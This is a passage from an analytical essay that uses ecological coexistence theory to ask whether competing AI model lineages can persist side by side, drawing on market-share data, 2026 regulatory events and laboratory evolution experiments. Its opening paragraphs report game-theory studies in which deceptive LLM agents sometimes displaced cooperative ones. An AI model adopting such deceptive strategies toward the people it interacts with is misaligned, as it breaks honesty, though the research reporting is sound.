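Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had agents write programs that could read their opponents' programs. They measured how much each type of agent earned against every other type and put the results into the replicator equation. In a game about collecting coins, agents that maximized their own score displaced both cooperative and deceptive agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, the population could end up all cooperative or all deceptive, depending on its starting mix of agents.

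Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, applied the same method to neutral, benevolent and deceptive versions of one model. When the agents could not communicate, the neutral version usually won, but from some starting points the deceptive one could take over. When they could send messages, the benevolent version usually displaced the others. Its advantage was sometimes tiny. Against neutral opponents it earned 2.34 points a round, compared with 2.33 for a neutral agent.

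Either of the last two studies could have revealed a rock-paper-scissors cycle among its three types, but in both the population usually moved toward a single type. The other experiments were poorly suited to finding cycles. Payne and Alloui-Cros stopped after four updates, Willis and colleagues averaged over many generations and runs, and Zúñiga Bolívar's simulations ended at the first takeover.

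### Do AI models form loops or a ranking?

Comparisons of AI models mostly fit a ranking, with few loops in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A leaderboard doesn't prove this, because the Elo system used in chess produces ratings even when there are loops. The ratings then depend on who plays whom, according to *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024).

A better test is whether ratings predict the results between particular pairs. If A wins 60 percent of votes against B, and B wins 60 percent against C, the odds are 1.5 to 1 in both pairings. A simple ranking model multiplies these odds and predicts that A will beat C by 2.25 to 1, or 69 percent of votes. If the three formed a loop, A would win less than half of the votes against C.

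*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. Direct contests between unrelated models were on average almost exactly as one-sided as their results against shared opponents implied, but contests between close relatives were more one-sided. For example, Llama 3 70B won 65 percent of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, although their other results implied 60 percent. The simple formula therefore fails for close relatives, but this isn't a loop, because the stronger model still wins more often. Statistical models that allow for loops predicted new votes hardly any better than those that don't.

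AI judges produce similar results. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found no loops in the overall results of 20 models when the judge saw each pair of answers in both orders. On individual questions, GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts on three models formed a loop 4 to 8 percent of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's did so 21 to 23 percent of the time. Deciding the three comparisons by coin flip would produce a loop 25 percent of the time, so the weaker judge may often have been close to guessing.

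Some evidence does suggest that cycles exist. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) looked at cases on Arena in which one model won most of its votes against a second, and the second won most of its votes against a third. The best ranking method put the three in that order only 77 percent of the time. But small samples can easily produce such conflicts. A model that truly wins 52 percent of votes against a rival will still lose a contest of 50 votes about a third of the time. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) found some cycles among 20 early chatbots, with an average of about 170 conversations per pair, although its rankings mostly agreed with Arena's.

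Even a real loop in votes would not necessarily produce a cycle in the market. Suppose a third of buyers care only about price, a third only about speed and a third only about accuracy. In the earlier table, A would beat B by two votes to one, B would beat C, and C would beat A. But with all three lineages on sale, each would keep the third of buyers it suited best. They would coexist because they had separate niches.

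A loop among business strategies seems more plausible than one among models. In one possible loop, innovators pay for research, copiers pay less to distill the innovators' models, and static developers pay for neither. Innovators outsell static developers, copiers undercut innovators, and static developers undercut copiers once there is nothing new to copy. The three *E. coli* strains form the same kind of loop. In the flask, only the resistant strain survived, which would correspond to a market of copiers with nobody to copy. But unlike a bacterium, a copier could stop paying for distillation or start doing research, so the most common strategy might keep changing while the same lineages stayed in business.

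## Do changing conditions keep weaker lineages alive?

A sample of lake water can contain dozens of species of phytoplankton (drifting microbes that live on sunlight), although they compete for only a few resources, such as light, nitrate, phosphate and iron. In 1961 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson called this the paradox of the plankton, because at a steady state species should not outnumber the factors that limit them. He suggested that a lake may never reach a steady state. If summer favors one species and autumn another, each may lose its advantage before it eliminates the rest.

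AI lineages also face changing conditions, since chip prices, regulations and customers' needs can all shift within months. However, these shifts do not automatically keep weaker lineages alive.

### Taking turns is not enough

In the earlier example of two lineages whose ranking depended on the price of chips, the first lineage's break-even price is 10 cents below the second's when chips are cheap and 20 cents above it when they are expensive. If each 10 cents of difference lets the lineage with the lower break-even price grow 1 percentage point a week faster, the first grows 1 point faster when chips are cheap, and the second grows 2 points faster when they are expensive.

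If chips are cheap half the time, the second lineage leads by an average of 0.5 points a week. It still displaces the first, but takes about 18 years to go from an equal share to 99 percent. Changing conditions therefore delay exclusion but don't prevent it. They would have to help each lineage more when it is rare to produce stable coexistence.

### Holding something in reserve

Suppose a lineage's population multiplies by 1.5 in good periods and by 0.65 in bad ones. The average of these factors is above 1, but the lineage declines because one good and one bad period together multiply it by 1.5 × 0.65 = 0.975. Now suppose half of the population is in a reserve that neither grows nor shrinks. The factors become 1.25 and 0.825, and their product is 1.03, so the lineage grows.

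The reserve helps because a population's long-run growth rate is roughly its average growth rate minus half the variance. Here the reserve halves average growth, from 7.5 to 3.75 percent per period, but it cuts the variance to a quarter. For an AI lineage, customers on long contracts could serve as a reserve.

Biologists call this strategy bet-hedging. Protection from bad periods, or buffering, is also part of the storage effect, the best-known explanation of how changing conditions maintain diversity. Buffering is not enough on its own, because a common lineage can hold a reserve just as easily as a rare one.

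### The storage effect

Suppose 30 percent of all customers' contracts come up for renewal each quarter. Lineages win these contracts in proportion to their share multiplied by their current appeal. A is twice as appealing as B in one quarter, B is twice as appealing as A in the next, and so on. If B is rare, nearly all renewals would otherwise go to A, so B's customer base multiplies by

0.7 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3 in a good quarter

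0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 in a bad one

The product is 1.105, so B grows by about 10 percent every two quarters. A would do the same if it were rare, so the two coexist. If every contract came up for renewal each quarter, B's factors would be 2 and 0.5, so it would not grow overall.

A weaker lineage can survive in this market too. If B is 10 percent less appealing than before in every quarter, it still grows when rare, and its share eventually swings between 18 and 21 percent. It disappears only if it is more than about 15 percent less appealing.

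Johnson, Godoy and Hastings (2022), in *The storage effect is not about bet-hedging or population stage-structure*, list three requirements for the storage effect:

- Competitors respond differently to conditions. Here, a good quarter for A is a bad one for B.
- Conditions and competition interact, usually so that competition does less harm in bad times. Contracts have this effect because B can't lose customers who are not up for renewal.
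- Good conditions for a competitor bring more competition when it is common. In A's good quarters, its own appeal makes renewals harder to win. B is too rare to have this effect, so it gets good quarters without the crowding.

The third requirement gives rare lineages their advantage. In the example, A is better hedged than B, because A's customer base stays almost constant while B's swings up and down. But B grows because its average factor is 1.075, while A's is 1.

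Johnson and colleagues argue that ecologists focus too much on seeds and other life stages that can survive until conditions improve. These stages are neither necessary nor sufficient for species to coexist under changing conditions. In one of their models, plankton have no resting stage, but growth depends on the nutrient uptake rate multiplied by the amount of nutrient. A shortage therefore slows a species' growth less when its uptake rate is low, and this interaction can take the place of a resting stage.

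It also matters whether changing conditions affect competition. According to *Towards a heuristic understanding of the storage effect* (2022), annual plants can coexist through this effect if their germination rates fluctuate, but not if their seed yields do. This is because higher germination increases competition by crowding the field, whereas yield is determined after the plants have competed.

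If all competitors are equally strong and differ only in how they respond to conditions, the advantage each gains when rare is

−ζ(1 − ρ)θ

Here ζ measures the interaction between conditions and competition and is usually negative, θ measures how strongly good conditions lead to competition, and ρ is the correlation between the competitors' responses. The advantage vanishes as ρ approaches 1. In the contract example, if changing conditions shifted relative appeal by a factor of 1.2 instead of 2, a rare lineage would gain just 0.7 percent every two quarters.

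Species in nature often respond alike. Johnson and colleagues found positively correlated responses in eight of the 11 natural communities with enough data, and negatively correlated responses in only one. They also analyzed the fruit production of 11,187 plants from 19 species in a Spanish grassland. For all but one species, crowding did less harm where the soil was dry, as the second requirement predicts. They did not calculate how much this helped the species coexist.

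### Fluctuations that competitors create

Fluctuations can also help a competitor whose growth responds more strongly to extremes. Suppose A's developer builds its own data centers and cannot expand quickly when prices are high, while B's developer rents chips and can. Their weekly growth depends on the market price of work as follows:

| Price | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | −1.7% | −2.4% |
| $1.00 | 0% | −0.4% |
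| $1.10 | +0.2% | 0% |
| $2.00 | +1.7% | +3.6% |

A has the lower break-even price, so it displaces B if the price is steady. But if the price is $0.50 half the time and $2 the other half, A's average growth is zero and B's is 0.6 percent a week. Ecologists call this relative nonlinearity, because the competitors' growth curves bend by different amounts. It explains Armstrong and McGehee's finding that more competitors than resources can coexist while their populations fluctuate.

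Coexistence also requires price swings to shrink when B is common. This might happen if A's new data centers tend to open after a boom has passed and cause a glut, while the price settles at $1.10 in a market dominated by B. Each lineage would then grow when the other is common, B during booms and A while the price is steady. If the price swung as widely when B was common as when A was, B would displace A.

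In 1999 the ecologists Jef Huisman and Franz Weissing showed that competition for three or more resources can produce endless fluctuations even in constant conditions. In their model, a species may use up a resource that a rival is better at competing for. That rival takes over, depletes another resource, and gives way to a third species. These cycles, which can become chaotic, let many species coexist on a few resources.

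Other ecologists soon objected that this requires an unusual combination of needs. In a later experiment, Elisa Benincà and her colleagues kept plankton from the Baltic Sea under constant laboratory conditions for more than six years, and the populations fluctuated chaotically throughout. But some of the species ate others, so competition was not the only possible cause. AI lineages might also fluctuate as chips, electricity and expert time become scarce in turn, although developers could foresee a shortage and redesign their models.

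### Does disturbance prevent exclusion?

The ecologist Joseph Connell argued in 1978 that tropical forests and coral reefs are most diverse when storms and other disturbances are neither too rare nor too frequent. When disturbances are rare, the best competitors displace the rest, and when they are frequent, only the hardiest or fastest-spreading species survive. This became known as the intermediate disturbance hypothesis.

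In 2013 Jeremy Fox argued that ecologists should abandon the intermediate disturbance hypothesis, which predicts that diversity peaks at intermediate levels of disturbance. Field studies found that peak less than a fifth of the time, and he thought the usual explanations for it were wrong. One of them is that disturbance keeps populations too small to compete strongly. But a disturbance that harms all competitors equally leaves the best one with its advantage. Suppose lineage A's population multiplies by 1.30 a month and lineage B's by 1.25, and outages then shut down a fifth of each every month. The factors fall to 1.04 and 1.00, and A still gains on B by 4 percent a month. If disturbance instead slowed growth so that A's advantage was half as large, exclusion would still happen but would take twice as long.

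Douglas Sheil and David Burslem replied that Connell's idea relied on a trade-off between species that reach open ground first and species that outcompete them later. Fox accepted that disturbance can maintain diversity through such trade-offs, the storage effect or relative nonlinearity. Random outages would therefore do little to keep weaker AI lineages alive. New chips or rules might do more, if the weaker lineages were consistently quicker to adapt and their rivals took time to catch up.

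### Stored weights as a seed bank

A displaced model can survive as stored weights, much as a plant can survive as dormant seeds in the soil. Many old models never become dormant because they remain available. *Forty Questions* (2026) records that 14 versions of Claude were available through OpenRouter in late September 2026, including Opus 4.1, despite the release of six later Opus models. Claude 3 Haiku, Granite 4.1 8B and Hermes 4 70B left OpenRouter during the study, but the last two are open-weight models, so users can still run them elsewhere.

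Reviving a model requires chips, compatible software and a reason to run it. Suppose the software work costs $200,000, the chips cost $50,000 a month and the revived model would earn $100,000 a month. Revival is then profitable only if the favorable conditions last more than four months.

User demand sometimes keeps an older model available for a time. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT but brought it back for paying users within days, after many complained. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, 641 days after its release, despite a movement of users who wanted to keep it.

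Stored weights do not decay, but they become less competitive as rivals improve. Unlike a seed, which may grow as well after five years as a fresh one, a model that returned after five years would probably have few uses left. Storing weights makes permanent extinction less likely, but it differs from the storage effect because it gives a rare lineage no advantage in winning customers.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

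A US government order in June 2026 unintentionally tested what happens when a leading model suddenly becomes unavailable. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), an order on June 12 barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the company disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's June 30 announcement that the government had lifted the controls and that access would begin to return the next day.

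Many users switched to another Claude model during Fable 5's withdrawal. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 GitHub developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days. Fable 5's share of their proposed code changes that named a Claude model or carried a Claude label fell from 82 percent before the withdrawal to 0.9 percent during it. In that period, 75 percent of these changes named Claude Opus 4.8. After access returned, Fable 5's share recovered to only 27 percent.

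The weak recovery does not show that developers had come to prefer Opus. One developer's software left out the model's name in many proposals, and excluding these raises Fable 5's share to about 37 percent. Anthropic had also just released Claude Sonnet 5, and Fable 5 came back on worse terms. Subscribers could use it for up to half of their weekly limit until July 12, after which it cost extra (Sharma 2026, *Claude Fable 5 promotion extended after backlash over early cutoff*).

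The withdrawal seems to have done these developers little harm. They proposed about as many changes per day as before, and access to Fable 5 raised the share accepted within a week by only 1.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. However, developers accepted most of their own changes, so the acceptance rate is a poor measure of quality.

Hua's data can't show how many developers moved to rivals, but OpenRouter's data give some indication. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post about the ban, puts Anthropic's share of weekly traffic at 19.1 percent before Fable 5's release, 20.7 percent in the week of the release and 17.6 percent in the last week of June. Over the same month, the share of GLM, a lineage from the Chinese company Z.ai, rose to 6.7 percent. The post gives GLM's initial share as zero, but its daily figures imply nearly 2 percent.

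*Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) described the shutdown as an opening for Chinese rivals. But Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a cheap open-weight model, four days after the shutdown began, and GLM might have grown without the shutdown. GLM gained more share than Anthropic lost, so some of its gains came from other lineages. The blog's data end before Fable 5 returned, so they cannot show whether the users who left came back.

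Anthropic's business recovered quickly, and the Claude lineage kept growing even though Fable 5 struggled after its return. The news report *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* says the company's revenue growth suffered in June, largely because of the restrictions, and then rebounded. Using corporate spending data, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that 43.5 percent of US businesses paid Anthropic in July, 1.1 percentage points more than in June. But in the month after its return, Fable 5 accounted for only 6 percent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11 percent of their spending on its models, which Ramp attributes to Fable 5's high price.

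### Which changes affect lineages differently?

Prices also changed in 2026. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the effective price of a million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68, after OpenAI and Anthropic had cut prices. The most expensive class of models' share of tokens fell from 53 percent in August to 45 percent, and some companies set defaults that steered staff toward cheaper models. These changes probably moved customers within lineages more than between them, because OpenAI and Anthropic both sell cheap and expensive models. Price cuts that most lineages make together do little to help a rare one.

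Regulation can affect lineages more unevenly. *Quantitative Analysis* notes that the US government also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6, so two leading American lineages faced limits at about the same time. GLM-5.2 remained free to download. Repeated restrictions like these could help open-weight lineages survive alongside stronger closed ones, especially if customers who switched stayed for a year or more. If most customers switched back as soon as access was restored, each restriction would help the weaker lineages for only a few weeks.

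## Do borders and slow spread protect weaker lineages?

A weaker lineage can survive in places where a stronger one does badly or has not yet arrived. Ecologists study three ways this can happen: local conditions can favor different competitors in different places, slow spread can delay exclusion, and a weak competitor that spreads fast can keep finding places a strong one has not reached.

### Different winners in different places

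Suppose lineage A dominates two countries. Lineage B's fitness is 1 percentage point a week higher than A's in B's home country and 2 points lower abroad. If instances never move, B takes over its home country and A keeps the other. If 2 percent of the instances in each country move to the other each week, B ends up with two instances at home for every one abroad, so its 1 percent gain at home cancels its 2 percent loss abroad. If more than 2 percent move, A displaces B in both countries.

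Local advantages should protect AI lineages better than they protect plants, because AI developers can stay out of markets where they would do badly, while plants can't choose where their seeds land.

How many lineages can coexist depends less on the number of places than on the number of kinds of place. *Coexistence coalitions in propagule disperser quasi-communities* (Aguirre, Capitán and Alonso, 2026) describes an early model by Iwasa and Roughgarden in which the number of species can't exceed the number of distinct types of site. In that model, a hundred countries with the same conditions would count as one type of site.

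Local advantages can also disappear. A lineage trained for Korean might once have been safe in South Korea, because GPT-3.5 scored only 16 on a test based on the country's university entrance exam. GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). South Korea now has more paying ChatGPT subscribers than any country except the United States.

### Slow spread only delays exclusion

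In a row of 100 markets, a superior lineage that starts in the middle and enters one new market on each side every year needs about 50 years to reach them all. If it instead spreads from every market it has reached to one new market a year, its total doubles each year and it needs only about seven years. The weaker lineage loses in both cases. Local spread preserved all three strains in the *E. coli* plate experiment only because each strain could beat one of the others.

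AI can spread much faster than this. Within weeks of its release in January 2025, DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded mobile app in 140 markets, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025). Distance alone gives a weaker lineage almost no protection from a rival that anyone can download.

### Surviving by spreading faster

A weak competitor can also last indefinitely if it spreads fast enough. Tilman (1994), in *Competition and biodiversity in spatially structured habitats*, developed the standard model of this trade-off between competition and colonization. The habitat consists of many sites, each of which is vacant or holds one species. Let p₁ and p₂ be the fractions of sites that the superior and inferior competitors occupy, c₁ and c₂ their colonization rates, and m the rate at which occupied sites become vacant. The superior competitor can take any site it doesn't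 already hold, so

dp₁/dt = c₁p₁(1 − p₁) − mp₁

The inferior competitor can take only vacant sites, and it loses a site whenever the superior one arrives:

dp₂/dt = c₂p₂(1 − p₁ − p₂) − mp₂ − c₁p₁p₂

The first equation is zero when p₁ = 1 − m/c₁. If the inferior competitor is rare, its growth rate is then

c₂(m/c₁) − m − c₁(1 − m/c₁) = c₂m/c₁ − c₁

This is positive if

c₂ > c₁²/m

For example, let m be 0.1 a month, c₁ 0.2 and c₂ 0.6. The superior competitor holds 1 − 0.1/0.2, or half of the sites. The inferior one needs a colonization rate above 0.2²/0.1 = 0.4, so it survives. Setting the second equation to zero gives its share:

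p₂ = m/c₁ − c₁/c₂ = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6

The last third of the sites is vacant at any given time.

The inferior competitor needs a steady supply of vacant sites. If m falls to 0.06, the superior competitor holds 70 percent of the sites, the threshold for c₂ rises to 0.67, and the inferior competitor dies out. It also dies out if m keeps its original value and the superior competitor spreads slightly faster, because raising c₁ from 0.2 to 0.25 raises the threshold to 0.625. If the superior competitor spread as fast as the inferior one, at 0.6, the threshold would be 3.6. *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions* uses this kind of model to study newcomers that escape the trade-off.

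Market shares can't show whether this mechanism is at work. *Competition–colonization trade-off can explain any observed abundances and assumed competitive hierarchies* (Hastings, McCann and Gellner, 2025) proves that any shares can arise from some set of colonization rates, whichever competitor is assumed to be superior. With m at 0.1, for instance, a superior competitor with a colonization rate of 0.11 would hold 10 percent of sites, and an inferior one with a rate of 0.37 would hold 60 percent.

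### What if the stronger competitor doesn't always win?

Tilman's model assumes that the superior competitor immediately displaces the inferior one every time it arrives. This assumption is the most fragile part of the argument. Aguirre and colleagues note that such displacement seems to occur among sea squirts and some grassland plants but appears negligible in tropical forests, where a seedling rarely displaces a full-grown tree.

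Without displacement, the two species compete only for vacant sites. Each can grow until the vacant fraction falls to m/c, which is 50 percent for the superior competitor in the example and 17 percent for the inferior one. The inferior competitor spreads faster and fills sites until the superior one can no longer replace its losses, so only the inferior one survives. This is Tilman's R* rule with vacant sites as the limiting resource.

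Partial displacement gives a result in between. Suppose the superior competitor succeeds in a fraction q of its attempts to take an occupied site. If it is rare and the inferior one holds 5/6 of the sites, it grows at the rate

0.2 × (1/6 + 5q/6) − 0.1

which is positive only if q is above 0.4. So if a better AI lineage won over only a third of the customers it approached who already had a supplier, it would be the one to disappear.

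### Are open-weight models the fast colonizers?

The model translates into AI terms roughly as follows:

| In the model | For AI lineages |
|---|---|
| Site | A company, government agency or phone maker that relies on one lineage |
| Loss | A project ends or a contract lapses, leaving the site without a lineage |
| Colonization | Each site that uses a lineage leads others to adopt it |
| Displacement | A site drops its lineage when a better one becomes available |

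The comparison with ecology is loose because a customer can use several lineages at once. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, which covers mostly rich countries, found that people who visit smaller chatbot sites almost always visit ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini too.

Open-weight models may seem like fast colonizers, and closed frontier models like strong competitors. Anyone with suitable hardware can install an open-weight model without asking its developer, and third parties help it spread. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing layer of intermediaries who compress, adapt and repackage other developers' models. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, one such intermediary, LM Studio Community, accounted for 16.4 percent of downloads from Hugging Face, compared with 9.6 percent for DeepSeek's own account.

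Wang and Siler-Evans (2026), in *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, tracked visits to 20 American and Chinese chatbot services from 135 countries. After DeepSeek released its R1 model, the Chinese services' share of visits rose from 3 to 13 percent in two months, then fell to about 6 percent by August 2025. This partly fits the pattern of a fast colonizer that loses sites to a stronger rival, but a product that many people tried out of curiosity would show the same rise and fall.

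The spread of chatbots doesn't match Tilman's model, in which the inferior competitor survives by reaching vacant sites first. American chatbots were already established almost everywhere before R1 appeared, and Chinese ones had a meaningful share only in China and Hong Kong. A closed model on a website can also reach a new country as quickly as an open-weight one. The analogy is more plausible for private deployments, where a company may not let its data leave its premises and an open-weight model can arrive years before a closed one.

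Several findings would count against the analogy even there:

- Closed models reach new customers just as quickly as open-weight ones.
- Customers who start with an open-weight model keep it after a better closed model becomes available to them.
- The best model is itself open-weight, so that one lineage is both the strongest and the fastest to spread.

Testing this would require following individual customers over time. If the analogy holds, many of them should start with an open-weight model and later replace it with a closed one, while the open-weight lineage survives by gaining new customers elsewhere.

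### Barriers between countries

Governments and companies have created several kinds of barrier that distance does not provide:

- **Chip controls.** Since November 19, 2026, the United States has required a license for advanced chips bound for data centers, anywhere in the world, that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also adds license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with exceptions for some American companies. According to BIS (2026), the agency that issued the rule, its purpose is to stop foreign companies from renting chips that they can't import.
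- **National bans.** On October 19, 2026, the US government told 102 civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove existing ones, including other companies' applications built on DeepSeek's technology. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026) notes that there was no public evidence that any agency had been using them. In *The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI* (2026), Cooper of Engadget relays a CNBC report that the government also wants to restrict American companies' use of Chinese models, which would affect far more customers.
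- **Providers' restrictions.** OpenAI never officially offered ChatGPT in mainland China, and in July 2024 it also began to block developers there from connecting their software to its models. Wang and Siler-Evans found that the change had a negligible effect on ChatGPT's growth worldwide. Restrictions may soon run the other way too, since China wants to limit foreign access to its own models, according to Радіо Свобода's *Китай хоче обмежити доступ до своїх ШІ-моделей із-за кордону*.
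- **Data location.** One stated reason for the US ban was that DeepSeek's servers are in China, as Chan (2026), in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban*, reports. An open-weight model on a local server avoids that problem, but the ban covers such uses anyway.
- **Sovereign AI.** Some governments support domestic models so as not to depend on foreign ones. These have won few users so far. Wang and Siler-Evans put chatbots from outside the United States and China at 0.15 percent of global visits.

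These barriers affect coexistence differently. A ban or a provider's restriction reserves some customers for other lineages. Chip controls make computing power scarcer for Chinese developers without reserving customers for any lineage, so they could weaken the lineages that the other barriers protect.

Borders also stop closed models more easily than open-weight ones. The June 2026 order on Fable 5 worked because Anthropic could switch the model off. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose this control once they publish a model's weights.

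### Which models do people use where?

Chinese models are most popular in countries where American services are restricted. Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's market share by country, and Wang and Siler-Evans measured visits to all major Chinese chatbots from January to August 2025:

| Country | Share | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|
| China | 89% | DeepSeek |
| Belarus | 56% | DeepSeek |
| Cuba | 49% | DeepSeek |
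| Russia | 43% | DeepSeek |
| Yemen | 35% | All major Chinese chatbots |
| United States | 4% | All major Chinese chatbots |

Chinese chatbots had more than 20 percent of visits in 11 countries and more than 10 percent in 30. DeepSeek's share was very low in South Korea and Israel, where established rivals met local needs.

More recent figures from Russia cover business use. In the first half of 2026, Yandex's own models processed 54 percent of the tokens on its cloud platform, Alibaba's Qwen 21 percent, DeepSeek 13.5 percent and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 7.5 percent, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). These shares give an effective number of about 2.8 lineages. Yandex's share is probably lower on other platforms, since this one is its own. The presence of GPT-OSS shows that an American lineage can cross a border that keeps out OpenAI's closed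 models.

All these figures leave out a lot of use. Counts of website visits exclude mobile apps, automated access by other software, and models that people run on their own machines. Excluding locally run models probably makes Chinese lineages look less common than they are, because many of them are open-weight while most leading American ones are closed.

Factors other than restrictions could also explain the pattern. Chinese chatbots had larger shares in poorer countries, but the correlation between share and income per person was only −0.25, so income accounts for about 6 percent of the variation between countries. Wang and Siler-Evans doubt that price matters much to ordinary users, since about 98 percent of ChatGPT's users pay nothing. Defaults may matter more. DeepSeek was often widely used where it was the default chatbot on Chinese-made phones, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's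 AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026).

Barriers also can't have been enough. Sanctions had driven many Western companies out of Russia well before 2025, yet Chinese chatbots had hardly any users there until R1 came out. A protected market helps a lineage only if its models are good enough that people want to use them.

### How much protection do borders give?

A barrier keeps a domestic lineage alive only if the market behind it can pay for new models. Suppose it costs $500 million a year to keep a lineage competitive, and each user brings in $10 a year after the cost of serving them. The lineage then needs 50 million users to break even. China has enough people for several such lineages, but Cuba, with about 10 million, would need a large subsidy to support even one.

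Countries that can't support their own lineage will probably use someone else's. Russia, Belarus and Cuba are all hard for American companies to serve, and DeepSeek has done well in each. Despite their many differences, they would be close to a single type of site in the Iwasa and Roughgarden model. Today's borders may therefore protect a Chinese group of lineages alongside an American one, plus a few supported by governments or large domestic companies, rather than one lineage per country.

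This protection could end quickly because copying software costs almost nothing. An island plant is safe until a rival's seeds cross the sea, but a closed model can enter a country on the day its government or the model's developer lifts a restriction. Such policies can change within months. The United States announced controls on exporting the weights of some advanced models in January 2025, said in May that it would not enforce them, and formally removed them in November 2026.

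Customers would switch lineages more slowly than the law changes. Suppose a protected lineage has 90 percent of a country's market when the legal barrier is removed, and its rival's fitness is 2 percentage points a week higher. The protected lineage's share would fall to 50 percent after ln(9)/0.02 = 110 weeks, or about two years. The protected lineage's developer could use that time to catch up or distill the rival's model.

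Physical barriers are slower to remove than legal ones. A country can't fix a shortage of chips, electricity or data centers by repealing a law, and users who must work offline will still need a model that runs on their own hardware. These conditions favor small, efficient models, but the developer of a leading lineage can make those too.

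## Can one ancestral model split into coexisting lineages?

Coexisting lineages can come from a single ancestor. One species of bacterium can evolve into several types that live side by side, and one AI model can have descendants that specialize in different work. Biologists call a rapid split into specialists an adaptive radiation.

A new type needs a niche, which may already be empty, as on a newly formed island, or may be created by the first type, whose waste can be food for another. A lasting split usually also needs a tradeoff that penalizes generalists, since a type that did everything well would displace the specialists. According to *Co‐Existence Slows Diversification in Experimental Populations of E. coli and P. fluorescens*, a new specialist can coexist with its ancestor if it is worse at using the ancestor's resources.

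### How a lineage branches

Suppose half of all spending on AI is for code and half is for translation. Each model devotes a fraction of its training budget to coding and the rest to translation, and its quality at each task is the square of the fraction it devotes to it. Models earn money from each task in proportion to their quality. If nearly all models devote x to coding, a rare descendant that devotes y changes its share each round by a factor of

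½ (y/x)² + ½ [(1 − y)/(1 − x)]²

A factor above 1 means that the descendant gains share:

| Existing models' budget for coding | Descendant with 10 points less | Descendant with 10 points more |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.88 | 1.26 |
| 40% | 0.96 | 1.13 |
| 50% | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 60% | 1.13 | 0.96 |
| 70% | 1.26 | 0.88 |

Small changes move the lineage toward an equal mix of coding and translation, whichever task it favors at first. Once it gets there, descendants that specialize slightly in either task gain share, so the lineage splits in two. The branches then move apart until one does only coding and the other only translation, a process called evolutionary branching.

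The split is stable. If coders fall to 20 percent of all models, they still earn half the money, so their share grows by a factor of 2.5. A generalist that divides its budget equally has a quarter of a specialist's quality at each task and loses half its share each round.

The result depends on how quality rises with spending. If quality rose with the square root of spending instead of the square, both factors at 50 percent would be slightly below 1, and the generalist would stay. Training usually has diminishing returns, and skills can carry over between tasks, so this example probably exaggerates how easily AI lineages would branch by task. Branching by size may be more likely, because a large model is usually more capable but also costs more to run.

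### Bacteria in still and shaken tubes

In 1998 the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Travisano started populations of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* from single cells in small tubes of broth. In tubes left still, three main types evolved within days. Smooth cells, which resembled the ancestor, lived in the liquid. Wrinkly spreaders formed a mat on the surface, where they could get more oxygen. Fuzzy spreaders seemed to live at the bottom. In shaken tubes, where conditions were the same throughout, the bacteria did not diversify.

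Rainey and Travisano then took samples from ten populations that had already diversified and grew each sample both with and without shaking for another two weeks. The still cultures stayed diverse, but the shaken ones quickly lost their diversity. So the types needed separate niches to persist as well as to evolve.

The researchers also introduced each type into a population of another, at about one cell per hundred. The rare type became more common in five of the six combinations. The exception was the fuzzy spreader, which could not invade a population of wrinkly spreaders. Wrinkly spreaders lose their advantage when they become common, because their mat gets too heavy and sinks.

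*Experimental evolution in biofilm populations* corrects one detail, explaining that fuzzy spreaders form rafts at the surface, which repeatedly collapse and re-form. It also describes experiments in which researchers stocked the tubes with specialists before adding the ancestor. In one, an early mat-forming type severely limited the ancestor's diversification. An AI lineage might likewise be less likely to branch into specialties that rivals already occupy.

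### Lenski's twelve populations

The biologist Richard Lenski started a much longer experiment in 1988, with 12 populations of *E. coli* in a simple environment. Lenski's *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli* reports that they have reached 75,000 generations. Each day, researchers move about 1 percent of each population to fresh liquid containing a little glucose. The bacteria then multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations.

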